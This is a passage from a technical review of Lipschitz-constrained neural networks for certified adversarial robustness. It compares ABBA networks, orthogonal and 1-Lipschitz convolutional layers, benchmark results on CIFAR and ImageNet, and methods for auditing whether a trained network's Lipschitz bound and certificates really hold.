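The table has no row for spectral normalisation. The closest methods in it are those that limit each layer, because they rely on the same product bound. In the 2019 thesis, the approximate version with a limit of 1 per layer reached 71.43% accuracy. A limit of 7 raised accuracy to 93.04%, but the Lipschitz constant grew to about 48,000.

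These results show that a uniform limit on each layer made it hard to train this nonnegative network well. They don't show whether spectral normalisation would have done better or worse, because it divides the whole matrix instead of clipping it.

Dividing a weight matrix by its largest singular value keeps nonnegative weights nonnegative, but it may weaken the signal badly. A 128 by 128 matrix with random entries between 0 and 1 has a largest singular value of about 64, and the next largest is about 6.5. After division by 64, the matrix shrinks any input orthogonal to the top singular direction to at most about a tenth of its length.

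No projection can fully avoid this conflict. The only square orthogonal matrices without negative entries are permutation matrices, which just reorder their inputs. A nonnegative layer that mixes its inputs must therefore shrink some directions more than others.

### ABBA networks

ABBA networks are meant to recover the accuracy lost to nonnegative weights while keeping a simple Lipschitz bound. All their weights are nonnegative except those in the first and last linear layers. The name comes from the form of the weight matrices in between, which contain two blocks, A and B, twice each:

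[[A, B], [B, A]].

An ABBA layer carries two copies of the signal, h and −h, so it can subtract using only positive weights. For example, it can compute x₁ − 2x₂ as x₁ + 2(−x₂), because −x₂ is also an input.

More generally, one can write any signed matrix W as A − B, where A holds its positive entries and B holds the sizes of its negative entries. The layer then turns the two copies into

Ah + B(−h) = Wh and Bh + A(−h) = −Wh.

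The copies are still exact opposites because the second uses the activation −R(−v) where the first uses R(v). For tanh, these activations are the same function. For ReLU, the second copy uses min(v, 0). A signed layer at the start creates the copies, and another at the end combines them.

Every ordinary network therefore has an ABBA form that computes the same function. Neacșu also proves that nonnegative ABBA networks are universal approximators, meaning they can approximate a broad class of functions as closely as desired.

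Her accuracy results for images fit this. "Baseline" means a network with weights of either sign:

| Dataset | Layers | Nonnegative | ABBA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Dense | 94.95% | 98.33% | 98.35% |
| MNIST (digits) | Convolutional | 93.27% | 98.70% | 98.68% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Dense | 84.56% | 90.02% | 90.00% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Convolutional | 83.09% | 90.17% | 90.20% |
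| Rock-Paper-Scissors (hands) | Convolutional | 67.30% | 99.08% | 98.86% |
| CelebA (faces, two classes) | Convolutional | 61.04% | 90.21% | 90.17% |

Nonnegative weights reduce accuracy by 3 to 7 points on the two simpler datasets and by around 30 points on hands and faces. This is probably because a nonnegative convolution can't subtract one neighbouring pixel from another, which is the usual way to detect an edge. ABBA networks stay within 0.22 points of the baseline accuracy.

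This comparison concerns the sign condition. Neacșu describes training ABBA networks with Lipschitz limits as a separate experiment, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy remains when the network must also give useful certificates.

### The Lipschitz bound of an ABBA network

For dense layers, Neacșu derives the bound

L ≤ ‖last layer‖ · ‖S_m ⋯ S₁‖ · ‖first layer‖,

where S = A + B for each of the ABBA layers in between. This is again the norm of a product, so the trainer can limit it with the same kind of projection. Convolutional layers have a similar bound.

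Converting an ordinary network to ABBA form makes A + B equal to W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The formula then reduces to the norm of the product of these absolute-value matrices, the bound that Pintore and Després showed can be worse than the product of the layer norms. In wide layers it can be much worse. A random 128 by 128 orthogonal matrix has norm 1, but taking the absolute value of its entries gives a matrix with a norm of about 9. For three such layers, the product of the layer norms is 1 and the ABBA bound is above 700.

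This is because the bound allows for changes that can't happen in a converted network. The two copies of the signal in such a network always move in opposite directions, so each layer acts on them as A − B, which is W. If they moved in the same direction, the layer would act as A + B.

So conversion preserves accuracy but may give a poor certificate. To get a good certificate, the network must be trained so that the product of the A + B matrices is small. This favours layers in which each neuron uses few inputs or neurons share few inputs, which is a different restriction from orthogonality.

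### ABBA networks against deel-lip, adversarial training and TRADES

On the four image datasets, Neacșu compared Lipschitz-constrained ABBA networks with three other defences: deel-lip, adversarial training and TRADES. Deel-lip trains signed networks with nearly orthogonal layers. TRADES penalises the network when its predictions for an original image and an altered version differ, and the user chooses the weight of this penalty.

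The accounts differ on how well ABBA networks performed. Neacșu writes in one part of a summary that they are competitive with robust signed networks, and in another that they outperform other state-of-the-art defences against white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's weights. Pesquet repeats the stronger claim in *ABBA Neural Networks*, an abstract for a talk. *ABBA neural networks*, a short description on the website of co-author Vasilescu, claims an advantage over standard adversarial training only "at high perturbations". None of them reports accuracy under attack.

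The claim about large perturbations is the most plausible. Adversarial training prepares a network for perturbations up to a chosen size, and the network's accuracy often drops quickly beyond that size. A Lipschitz-constrained network may therefore do better on large perturbations even if it does worse on smaller ones, though training the adversarially trained baseline on larger perturbations could narrow the difference.

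The settings matter just as much for deel-lip. A fair test would tune deel-lip's loss margin and weight separately from ABBA's Lipschitz limit, then compare networks with similar clean accuracy and report certified accuracy for both.

The results also may not carry over to larger networks. An ABBA layer has about twice as many free weights as the signed layer it replaces, and its full matrix is four times as large. Neacșu calls this growth one of the main obstacles to deep ABBA networks and leaves their scalability to future work.

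## Accuracy, certificates and cost on image benchmarks

Networks for larger images rely on convolutions, which are harder to constrain than dense layers because an orthogonal kernel doesn't guarantee an orthogonal convolution. Several groups have designed convolutional layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but most tested them with their own architecture, loss and training length. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) tested seven of these layers under equal conditions.

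All seven used the same architecture, loss and optimiser, with MaxMin activations and no batch normalisation. Each network trained for 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 GPU, so networks with slower layers completed fewer passes through the data. The networks had between 1.5 and 100 million weights. For each combination of layer, network size and dataset, Prach and colleagues tried 16 random settings of the learning rate and weight decay, and kept the one with the highest certified accuracy at 36/255 on held-out images. They tested neither plain spectral normalisation nor projection after each update.

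### How the layers work

BCOP, which Li and colleagues introduced in their 2019 paper on gradient attenuation, builds an orthogonal convolution from small pieces. One piece splits the channel vector at each pixel into two orthogonal parts, leaves one in place and moves the other to the neighbouring pixel. This preserves the total length, so the piece is orthogonal. A k by k kernel needs 2k − 1 matrices, which the layer makes orthogonal by Björck iteration. The iteration slows training, but the finished kernel runs as fast as an ordinary one.

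The Cayley layer uses a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution with wrap-around edges into a separate multiplication by a c by c matrix at each frequency, where c is the number of channels. The layer makes each matrix orthogonal with the Cayley transform (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, which requires inverting a matrix. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 frequencies, and doubling its width and height quadruples that number. LOT, another layer in the comparison, also works frequency by frequency but computes the polar factor, the nearest orthogonal matrix, with ten rounds of Newton's method.

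SOC (skew orthogonal convolution) uses the matrix exponential, which turns any matrix with Aᵀ = −A into an orthogonal one:

exp(A)x = x + Ax + A²x/2 + A³x/6 + …

Each further term applies the convolution A once more. SOC keeps 5 terms during training and 12 afterwards. It scales A to a norm of at most 1, so the omitted terms add up to at most about 1% of the input's length with 5 terms and a few billionths with 12. SOC applies the repeated convolutions to the images themselves, so the extra computation remains after training.

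Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, proposed AOL, which rescales each column of a free matrix P separately. It multiplies column i by

dᵢ = 1 / √(Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ).

The entries of PᵀP are the inner products of P's columns. If D is the diagonal matrix of the dᵢ, then PD has norm at most 1. To see this, write out the squared length of PDx and apply ab ≤ ½(a² + b²) to each pair of terms:

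‖PDx‖² ≤ Σᵢ dᵢ²xᵢ² Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ = ‖x‖².

AOL turns diag(3, 1, 0.5) into the identity, whereas spectral normalisation gives diag(1, 0.333, 0.167). AOL shrinks columns more when they overlap. For example, [[1, 1], [0, 1]] becomes a matrix with singular values of 1 and 0.41. Training can avoid this extra shrinkage by making the columns orthogonal, and Prach and Lampert report that the learned weights end up close to orthogonal.

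CPL (convex potential layer) has a shortcut connection and an activation built in:

f(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

If two inputs to CPL differ by Δx, their outputs differ by (I − (2/‖W‖²) WᵀΛW)Δx, where the diagonal matrix Λ holds slopes between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues of WᵀΛW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so the eigenvalues of the full matrix lie between −1 and 1, and the layer can't lengthen Δx. Like spectral normalisation, CPL needs only the largest singular value of W. But it doesn't suppress weak directions, because components that W maps to nearly zero pass through the shortcut almost unchanged. The seventh layer, SLL, combines CPL's form with AOL's rescaling.

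### Memory and speed

The figures in the table come from the complexity formulas of Prach and colleagues, applied to one layer with 256 channels, a 3 by 3 kernel, 32 by 32 images and a batch of 256. They assume 4 bytes per number and, for BCOP, 20 Björck iterations. The figures are rough because the formulas include only the largest terms.

| Layer | Convolutions per image, training | After training | Training memory for images | Training memory for weights |
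|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 0.27 GB | 2 MB |
| AOL | 1 | 1 | 0.27 GB | 12 MB |
| BCOP | 1 | 1 | 0.27 GB | 23 MB |
| CPL | 2 | 2 | 0.81 GB | 3 MB |
| SLL | 2 | 2 | 0.81 GB | 12 MB |
| SOC | 5 | 12 | 1.34 GB | 2 MB |
| Cayley | Fourier | Fourier | 0.67 GB | 400 MB |
| LOT | Fourier | Fourier | 0.81 GB | 10.7 GB |

Measured training times differ less than one would expect from the number of convolutions. CPL took only slightly longer per epoch than an ordinary network, and SOC about three times as long. AOL and SLL were close to ordinary speed in small networks but slower in large ones, because the computation on their weights grows with the cube of the number of channels. Cayley, LOT and BCOP took much longer. The largest LOT network didn't fit in 80 GB of memory.

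### Accuracy after 24 hours

Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at 36/255, both in per cent, for the network size with the highest certified accuracy. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs, and Imagenette has 10 classes of larger ones.

| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 73.7 / 61.5 | 44.3 / 31.4 | 30.3 / 21.0 | 83.7 / 79.9 |
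| BCOP | 74.6 / 61.5 | 43.7 / 31.2 | 27.6 / 17.2 | 84.5 / 80.1 |
| Cayley | 74.2 / 61.1 | 43.9 / 30.5 | 29.6 / 19.5 | 81.2 / 75.8 |
| CPL | 76.8 / 65.2 | 45.2 / 33.2 | 29.8 / 20.3 | 86.5 / 82.4 |
| LOT | 76.6 / 64.6 | 45.2 / 32.5 | 32.5 / 21.9 | not reported |
| SLL | 75.3 / 62.8 | 42.8 / 30.5 | 27.9 / 18.8 | 83.4 / 78.0 |
| SOC | 76.9 / 66.3 | 47.3 / 34.9 | 32.1 / 21.2 | 83.6 / 78.4 |

These 2024 scores come from short training runs, so they are useful for comparing the layers but don't show the best certified accuracy available. Under the time limit, the second-largest networks usually did better than the largest, which completed fewer passes through the data.

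The results weaken the case for strict orthogonality. CPL isn't orthogonal, yet it had higher certified accuracy than BCOP and Cayley on all four datasets. Prach and colleagues found no evidence that layers which can shrink signals have vanishing gradients. They suggest that initialisation matters more. Layers with a natural shortcut (CPL, SLL and SOC) generally did best, followed by those that start as the identity (AOL and LOT). Speed didn't explain the ranking, since SOC and LOT were among the best layers despite being slow.

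### Choosing a layer for one GPU and one day

Suppose a user has one A100 for 24 hours and wants a CIFAR-10 classifier that certifies as many images as possible at 36/255. The table shows four candidates at the second-largest network size. The memory figures are for the example layer above, not for the whole network.

| | AOL | BCOP | CPL | SOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for the example layer | 0.28 GB | 0.29 GB | 0.81 GB | 1.34 GB |
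| Training hours | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Convolutions per layer after training | 1 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Clean accuracy | 73.4% | 74.0% | 76.6% | 76.9% |
| Certified accuracy | 61.0% | 60.5% | 65.1% | 66.3% |

CPL is the sensible default. SOC certifies 1.2 points more but needs six times as many convolutions per prediction. Its advantage is also not large relative to the sampling error, which is about half a point for each network on 10,000 test images. AOL makes sense if the classifier must run as fast as an ordinary one, but it loses about 4 points.

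Prach and colleagues also recommend CPL overall and consider it the most promising layer for larger images. However, CPL is sensitive to weight initialisation, and one of its CIFAR-100 networks failed with numerical errors in the longer runs.

### Block reflector layers

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, found a faster way to compute orthogonal weights. Their layer, BRO, takes a free matrix V with m rows and n columns, where n is smaller than m, and computes

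W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This reverses every vector in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves vectors perpendicular to that space unchanged, so it preserves the length of every vector. For example, with V = (1, 1)ᵀ, W maps (a, b) to (−b, −a). For convolutions, BRO applies the formula at each frequency, as the Cayley layer does.

The matrix to invert is only n by n, and Lai and colleagues set n to between an eighth and a half of m. The formula needs no iteration, so rounding is its only source of error. But one BRO layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix, because W is always symmetric. For example, it can't represent a rotation by 90 degrees, although two BRO layers in a row can.

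BRONet, the network built from these layers, follows the design of LiResNet, an earlier network that controls its Lipschitz constant through the loss. LiResNet estimates each layer's norm by power iteration and is trained for a large score gap relative to the resulting bound. BRONet still treats its first layers this way because Lai and colleagues found that it helped training.

They also introduced a loss called logit annealing. A network with a small Lipschitz constant can't widen every gap at once, so this loss reduces the influence of training images that already have a wide gap and focuses training on those with more room to improve.

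### How LipNeXt stays on the set of orthogonal matrices

Cayley, LOT and BRO compute orthogonal weights from free ones in every forward pass and differentiate through that computation. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, store the orthogonal matrix itself and change the update so that the matrix stays orthogonal. In its basic form, an update of an orthogonal matrix X works like this:

1. Compute the ordinary gradient G.
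2. Form A = −α(XᵀG − GᵀX)/2, where α is the step size. This keeps only the part of the step that runs along the set of orthogonal matrices.
3. Replace X with X exp(A).

Because Aᵀ = −A, exp(A) is orthogonal, and so is its product with X. In two dimensions, A has the form [[0, −a], [a, 0]], and the update turns X by the angle a. A straight step X + XA would lengthen every vector by a factor of √(1 + a²).

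LipNeXt combines this update with Adam. The pseudocode in the paper leaves out the multiplication by Xᵀ, so the matrix it exponentiates doesn't generally satisfy Aᵀ = −A. The formula is a better guide for reimplementing the method.

Computing a matrix exponential exactly is slow, but a few terms of its series are enough when the step is small. If A has a Frobenius norm below 0.05, LipNeXt approximates the exponential of A by I + A + ½A². Each such step multiplies a singular value by at most 1.0000002, but over 1,250 updates the product bound of a network with 64 such matrices could grow by up to 1.6%, not counting rounding errors.

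At the end of each epoch, LipNeXt computes a full singular value decomposition of every matrix and replaces the matrix with its polar factor, which is the exact projection. Leaving out this step lowered certified accuracy by 0.9 to 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.5 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-100, depending on the radius.

Projecting after every update would be impractical for the LipNeXt with a billion weights, which has 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. Kastner and colleagues measured 51 milliseconds for decomposing a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, so if the time grows with the cube of the width, each of these would take about 3.3 seconds. Eight processors would then need about 26 seconds to project all 64. Doing this after each of the 1,250 updates in an epoch would add about 9 hours to the 8.9 minutes the epoch otherwise takes, while projecting once per epoch would add less than half a minute.

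Exact projection can still be useful in very large networks if the update itself keeps the weights close to the constraint set, because projection then only has to remove the small errors that build up.

### Replacing convolutions with shifts

The update works on matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels. LipNeXt avoids the problem by moving channels between pixels. Each block multiplies the channels of every pixel by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts a sixteenth of the resulting channels by one pixel in each of the four directions, and multiplies by Rᵀ. A second orthogonal matrix then mixes the channels again. Combining neighbouring matrices reduces this to two matrix products per pixel, compared with nine for an ordinary 3 by 3 convolution.

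A rotation, a shift and a rotation back amount to an orthogonal 3 by 3 convolution with zeros in the corners, although Hu and colleagues call the design convolution-free. This convolution closely resembles the pieces BCOP uses to build its kernels.

They justify the shifts with a theorem that if a convolution acts on one channel at a time and preserves all lengths, its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. Their proof uses only the facts that the entries sum to ±1 and their squares sum to 1. The kernel (⅔, ⅔, −⅓) has both properties but three nonzero entries, so the proof is incomplete. This kernel also preserves lengths on a ring of three pixels, so the theorem needs the additional assumption that the image is large compared with the kernel.

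With that condition, a short argument works. Suppose a one-dimensional kernel has several nonzero entries, and let d be the distance between the first and the last. Take two images that each have one bright pixel, with the two pixels d apart. These images are at right angles, and a length-preserving map would keep them so. But their outputs overlap at exactly one pixel, where both are nonzero, so the outputs aren't at right angles and the convolution can't preserve length.

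Removing the shifts reduced certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%, because the network couldn't combine information from different pixels. Shifting every channel gave 67.4%. Hu and colleagues suspect that the network then loses information about position.

LipNeXt also replaces MaxMin with an activation that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. This raised certified accuracy by half a percentage point.

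### Current benchmark scores

The scores below come from Lai et al. and Hu et al. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. Rows with the same letter are the fairest to compare because they use the same data, the same kind of loss and networks of similar size. Rows with a dash differ from the others in data, loss or network size. "Generated" means that the training set also included images generated by a diffusion model.

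| Group | Network | Weights (millions) | Extra data | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-10 certified | CIFAR-100 certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | LiResNet | 83 | None | 81.0 | 53.0 | 69.8 / 56.3 / 42.9 | 40.2 / 28.3 / 19.2 |
| A | BRONet | 68 | None | 81.0 | 53.6 | 70.2 / 57.1 / 43.0 | 40.2 / 28.6 / 19.2 |
| A | LipNeXt | 64 | None | 81.5 | 53.3 | 71.2 / 59.2 / 45.9 | 41.3 / 30.5 / 21.8 |
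| – | LipNeXt | 256 | None | 85.0 | 57.4 | 73.2 / 58.8 / 43.3 | 44.1 / 31.9 / 22.2 |
| – | AOL | 136 | None | 71.6 | 43.7 | 64.0 / 56.4 / 49.0 | 33.7 / 26.3 / 20.7 |
| B | LiResNet, logit annealing | 83 | Generated | 86.7 | 61.1 | 78.1 / 67.0 / 54.2 | 48.9 / 37.5 / 27.6 |
| B | BRONet, logit annealing | 68 | Generated | 87.2 | 61.6 | 78.3 / 67.4 / 54.5 | 49.1 / 37.7 / 27.2 |
| – | LipNeXt | 256 | Generated | 88.2 | 62.1 | 79.2 / 68.0 / 54.9 | 51.2 / 38.5 / 27.5 |
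| – | LipNeXt | 512 | Generated | 92.7 | 63.6 | 81.7 / 68.6 / 55.8 | 55.2 / 39.2 / 28.3 |

At similar model size and without extra data, LipNeXt's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 1.0 to 2.9 percentage points higher than BRONet's. Adding generated images makes a larger difference, raising BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.6% to 78.3% at the smallest radius and from 42.5% to 54.5% at the largest. BRONet was trained with logit annealing both with and without the generated images. Brau and colleagues, citing Prach and Lampert, report that each doubling of the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

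More weights don't improve accuracy at every radius. Without extra data, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million weights raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. The older AOL network still has the highest certified accuracy at that radius among networks trained without extra data, but its clean accuracy is about 10 points lower.

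Increasing the model from 256 to 512 million weights improved accuracy unevenly. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 4.5 points and certified accuracy at 72/255 by only 0.6, while on CIFAR-100 certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by more than clean accuracy. The results table shows no spread over repeated runs, so these gains need confirmation.

The next table covers ImageNet, with the same conventions except that the groups are separate from those above.

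| Group | Network | Weights (millions) | Extra data | Clean | Certified at 36 / 72 / 108 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | LiResNet | 98 | None | 47.3 | 35.3 / 25.1 / 16.9 |
| C | BRONet | 86 | None | 48.8 | 36.4 / 25.8 / 17.5 |
| – | BRONet, logit annealing | 86 | None | 49.3 | 37.6 / 27.9 / 19.6 |
| – | LipNeXt | 1,000 | None | 55.9 | 40.3 / not reported |
| – | LipNeXt | 2,000 | None | 57.0 | 41.2 / not reported |
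| D | LiResNet, logit annealing | 98 | Generated | 51.0 | 39.4 / 29.2 / 20.6 |
| D | BRONet, logit annealing | 86 | Generated | 52.3 | 40.7 / 30.3 / 21.6 |

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt leads by 3 points at this radius, which is true compared with networks trained without extra data. But a BRONet with 86 million weights, trained with 2 million generated images, certifies slightly more than the LipNeXt with a billion weights, and only half a point less than the one with two billion. LipNeXt's advantage is clearer at a radius of 1, about seven times larger, where the two-billion-weight network certifies 22.4% of the images, compared with 14.2% for a much smaller and older LiResNet.

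LipNeXt trains quickly for its size. With a billion weights, it takes 8.9 minutes per epoch on eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet. One reason is that LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit number format, whereas BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision. At 10.5 minutes per epoch, BRONet's 400 epochs on ImageNet take about 70 hours, or 560 processor-hours. Hu and colleagues don't state how many epochs LipNeXt needs.

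### Does exact projection help on large images?

Partial comparisons in these studies suggest that the choice of layer has a modest effect. No study compares exact projection with approximate projection or plain spectral normalisation on large images while keeping everything else the same.

Lai and colleagues changed LiResNet into BRONet one step at a time on ImageNet. At a radius of 36/255, logit annealing raised certified accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6%, a different pooling layer raised it to 37.1%, and the BRO layers raised it to 37.6%. At the two larger radii, the BRO layers added 1.1 and 0.8 points. This last step compares exactly orthogonal layers with layers whose Lipschitz constant is controlled through the loss. The loss-based method estimates norms by power iteration, as spectral normalisation does, but doesn't divide the weights by them.

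They also inserted seven types of convolution into the same LiResNet design and trained with generated images. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 ranged from 76.4% with LOT to 78.3% with BRO, and controlling the Lipschitz constant through the loss gave 78.1%. But memory limits allowed only 2 layers with LOT and 6 with Cayley, compared with 12 for BRO, so the lower scores partly reflect shallower networks.

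In another of their tests, which kept depth and width equal, the widest of three networks reached a certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 of 35.5% with SOC, 36.1% with LOT and 36.7% with BRO. Of these layers, only LOT aims for the nearest orthogonal matrix, and this brought no clear advantage. All three layers compute their weights in the forward pass, so the result is only weak evidence about projection after an update.

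LipNeXt's end-of-epoch projection provides the most direct evidence, but that experiment used small images and compared exact projection with no projection. A proper test would train the same network separately with the polar factor, a few Björck iterations and simple rescaling, tune the loss for each, and measure the final norms before certifying.

### The accuracy still lost

An ordinary wide residual network reaches about 96% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100 without extra data. ResNet-50, a standard network with about 25 million weights, reaches about 76% on ImageNet. The table compares these rounded figures with the best LipNeXt results without extra data.

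| Dataset | Ordinary, clean | LipNeXt, clean | LipNeXt, certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81% | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The constraint therefore still lowers clean accuracy by about 11 points on CIFAR-10, 24 on CIFAR-100 and 19 on ImageNet, even though the constrained ImageNet network is about 80 times larger than ResNet-50. Adding generated images to the training data narrows the gap to about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 17 on CIFAR-100, though an ordinary network might also improve with extra images.

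Part of this loss depends on the radius the user wants to certify. The billion-weight LipNeXt has 55.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet when trained for a certified radius of 36/255, but 40.2% when trained for a radius of 1. The architecture is the same, so the drop comes from the training settings for the larger radius.

### Why attention has no global Lipschitz bound

Transformers are missing from these tables because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer replaces each token, a vector that represents a patch of the image, with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights come from inner products between tokens, so changing a token also changes the weights. The farther apart the tokens are, the more a change in the weights moves the average.

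A small example shows that this sensitivity has no limit. Take three tokens that are single numbers, x, t and −t, and set all the layer's weight matrices to 1. The new value of the first token is

(x·e^(x²) + t·e^(xt) − t·e^(−xt)) / (e^(x²) + e^(xt) + e^(−xt)).

At x = 0, the three tokens have equal weight and the output is 0. Its slope there is (1 + 2t²)/3, which is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. Limiting the norms of the weight matrices doesn't help, because those norms are already 1 in this example.

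A finite bound is possible if the tokens have limited size, which is how Newhouse and colleagues bounded their weight-constrained transformers. Other researchers have changed attention itself. One variant replaces the inner product with the negative squared distance between tokens, which gives a finite constant, but the bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

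## Checking that the trained network keeps its bound

A certified accuracy is only as reliable as the Lipschitz bound behind it. Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues (2022), in *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks*, warn that many implementations enforce norm or orthogonality constraints only approximately, so a guarantee may need higher numerical accuracy or further processing after training. An audit of the finished network shows what it can really guarantee:

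1. Export the final weights, freeze them and switch the network to inference mode.
2. Compute an upper bound on the norm of every linear layer.
3. Find the constants of the preprocessing, activations, pooling and shortcut connections.
4. Multiply the constants along each chain, and add them where branches meet.
5. Recompute every certified radius from the exported network's scores and the new L.
6. Attack the certified images within their certified radii.

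The export comes before certification because a certificate applies only to the weights it was computed from. For example, a layer that runs three Björck rounds during training and 15 at export has slightly different weights after export, and therefore different scores.

Finding a bound above 1 doesn't necessarily mean retraining, because the certificate formula works with any valid L. Suppose a network has 20 layers and each norm is 1% above its limit of 1. Then

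L ≤ 1.01²⁰ = 1.22,

and a claimed radius of 0.141 becomes 0.141/1.22 = 0.116. To keep the original radius, a prediction needs a score gap of 0.244 instead of 0.2.

A tighter bound at the last layer can recover some of this loss. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, bound the gap between the scores of classes y and j directly. They multiply the norms of all earlier layers by the length of w_y − w_j, the difference between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix. That length is at most √2 times the last layer's norm, so the radius is at least as large as before. The auditor then has to check every competing class, because each has its own constant.

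### Why unfinished power iteration certifies too much

Power iteration measures how much a weight matrix stretches one vector, so until it converges, its estimate is below the spectral norm. A certified radius computed from this estimate is therefore too large. More iterations reduce the error but do not make the estimate an upper bound.

Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, measured this error on 100 random matrices of 2,000 by 1,000 entries, and compared power iteration with their own method:

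| Method | Average error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Power iteration, 10 rounds | −3.3% | 1.1 ms |
| Power iteration, 100 rounds | −0.14% | 10 ms |
| Power iteration, 1,000 rounds | −0.0002% | 104 ms |
| Gram iteration, 10 rounds | +0.0007% | 1.8 ms |
| Gram iteration, 12 rounds | +0.0000000004% | 2.1 ms |
| Full decomposition | reference | 1,470 ms |

If 20 layers each had the error in the first row, the true product of their norms would be 1.94 times the estimate, and a claimed radius of 0.141 would shrink to 0.073. The error is usually smaller in training, because the code doesn't restart from a random vector at every update.

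Programming errors can do far more damage. Tobler and colleagues examined the certifier of GloRo, a method by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson that trains networks for a large gap relative to their Lipschitz bound. To rescale a vector to length 1, the certifier's power iteration divided it by its length plus 10⁻⁹, which avoids dividing by zero. For a layer with very small weights, 10⁻⁹ is larger than the length, so the estimate of the layer's Lipschitz constant is too low.

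To exploit the fault, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This leaves the product of the norms almost unchanged, but GloRo reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, even though GloRo had certified those 8,682. An auditor can test any norm routine by scaling one layer down and the next one up and checking that the computed product stays the same.

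They also found that GloRo certified, at every radius, any input whose output scores were all equal, although such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary, and that when weights were extremely small, rounding made the computed Lipschitz constant 0, so every prediction passed.

The errors made little difference on networks that nobody had manipulated. GloRo certified 95.76% of the digit images at a radius of 0.3, and the formally verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues certified 95.74%. The two differed by 0.05 percentage points on clothing images and 0.30 on CIFAR-10.

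### Gram iteration bounds the norm from above

Gram iteration starts with M₀ = W and repeats

Mₖ₊₁ = MₖᵀMₖ.

Each round squares all the singular values, so the norm of Mₙ is ‖W‖ raised to the power 2ⁿ. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, which gives

‖W‖ ≤ ‖Mₙ‖_F^(1/2ⁿ).

The bound holds after any number of rounds. It tightens quickly because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the others. For diag(3, 1, 0.5), whose norm is 3, the two methods approach the answer from opposite sides:

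| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 | 3.0098 |
| 2 | 2.998 | 3.00006 |
| 3 | 2.99998 | 3.000000004 |

The entries of Mₖ soon become too large or too small for the computer's number format, so the program divides each matrix by its Frobenius norm and multiplies the factors back in at the end. Delattre and colleagues stress that leaving out this last step invalidates the upper bound.

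Gram iteration converges slowly when the largest singular values are equal, which is the goal of orthogonal training. In that case, each round only halves the error. A 256 by 256 orthogonal matrix has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 16, so ten rounds give a bound of 16^(1/1024) ≈ 1.0027. Over 20 such layers the bound would be 1.056, even though the weights are exactly orthogonal.

A different matrix norm avoids this. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) extends the upper bound to any norm for which ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖·‖B‖, such as the largest sum of absolute values in a row. For an orthogonal W, the matrix WᵀW is the identity, whose largest row sum is 1, so a single round gives the exact spectral norm. At least one round is needed, since [[1, 0], [1, 0]] has a largest row sum of 1 but a spectral norm of 1.41. The auditor can compute both bounds and keep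 the smaller.

### A reshaped kernel is not the convolution

As the convolutions in deel-lip showed, limiting the norm of a reshaped kernel R doesn't limit the convolution's norm to the same value, because R acts on a single patch of the image and patches overlap.

For a k by k kernel that moves s pixels at a time (the stride), the two norms satisfy

‖R‖ ≤ ‖convolution‖ ≤ ⌈k/s⌉ · ‖R‖,

where ⌈k/s⌉ is k/s rounded up. The left side holds because an image can contain the patch that R stretches most and be black everywhere else. For the right side, note that each pixel enters at most ⌈k/s⌉² patches, so the patches together are at most ⌈k/s⌉ times as long as the image.

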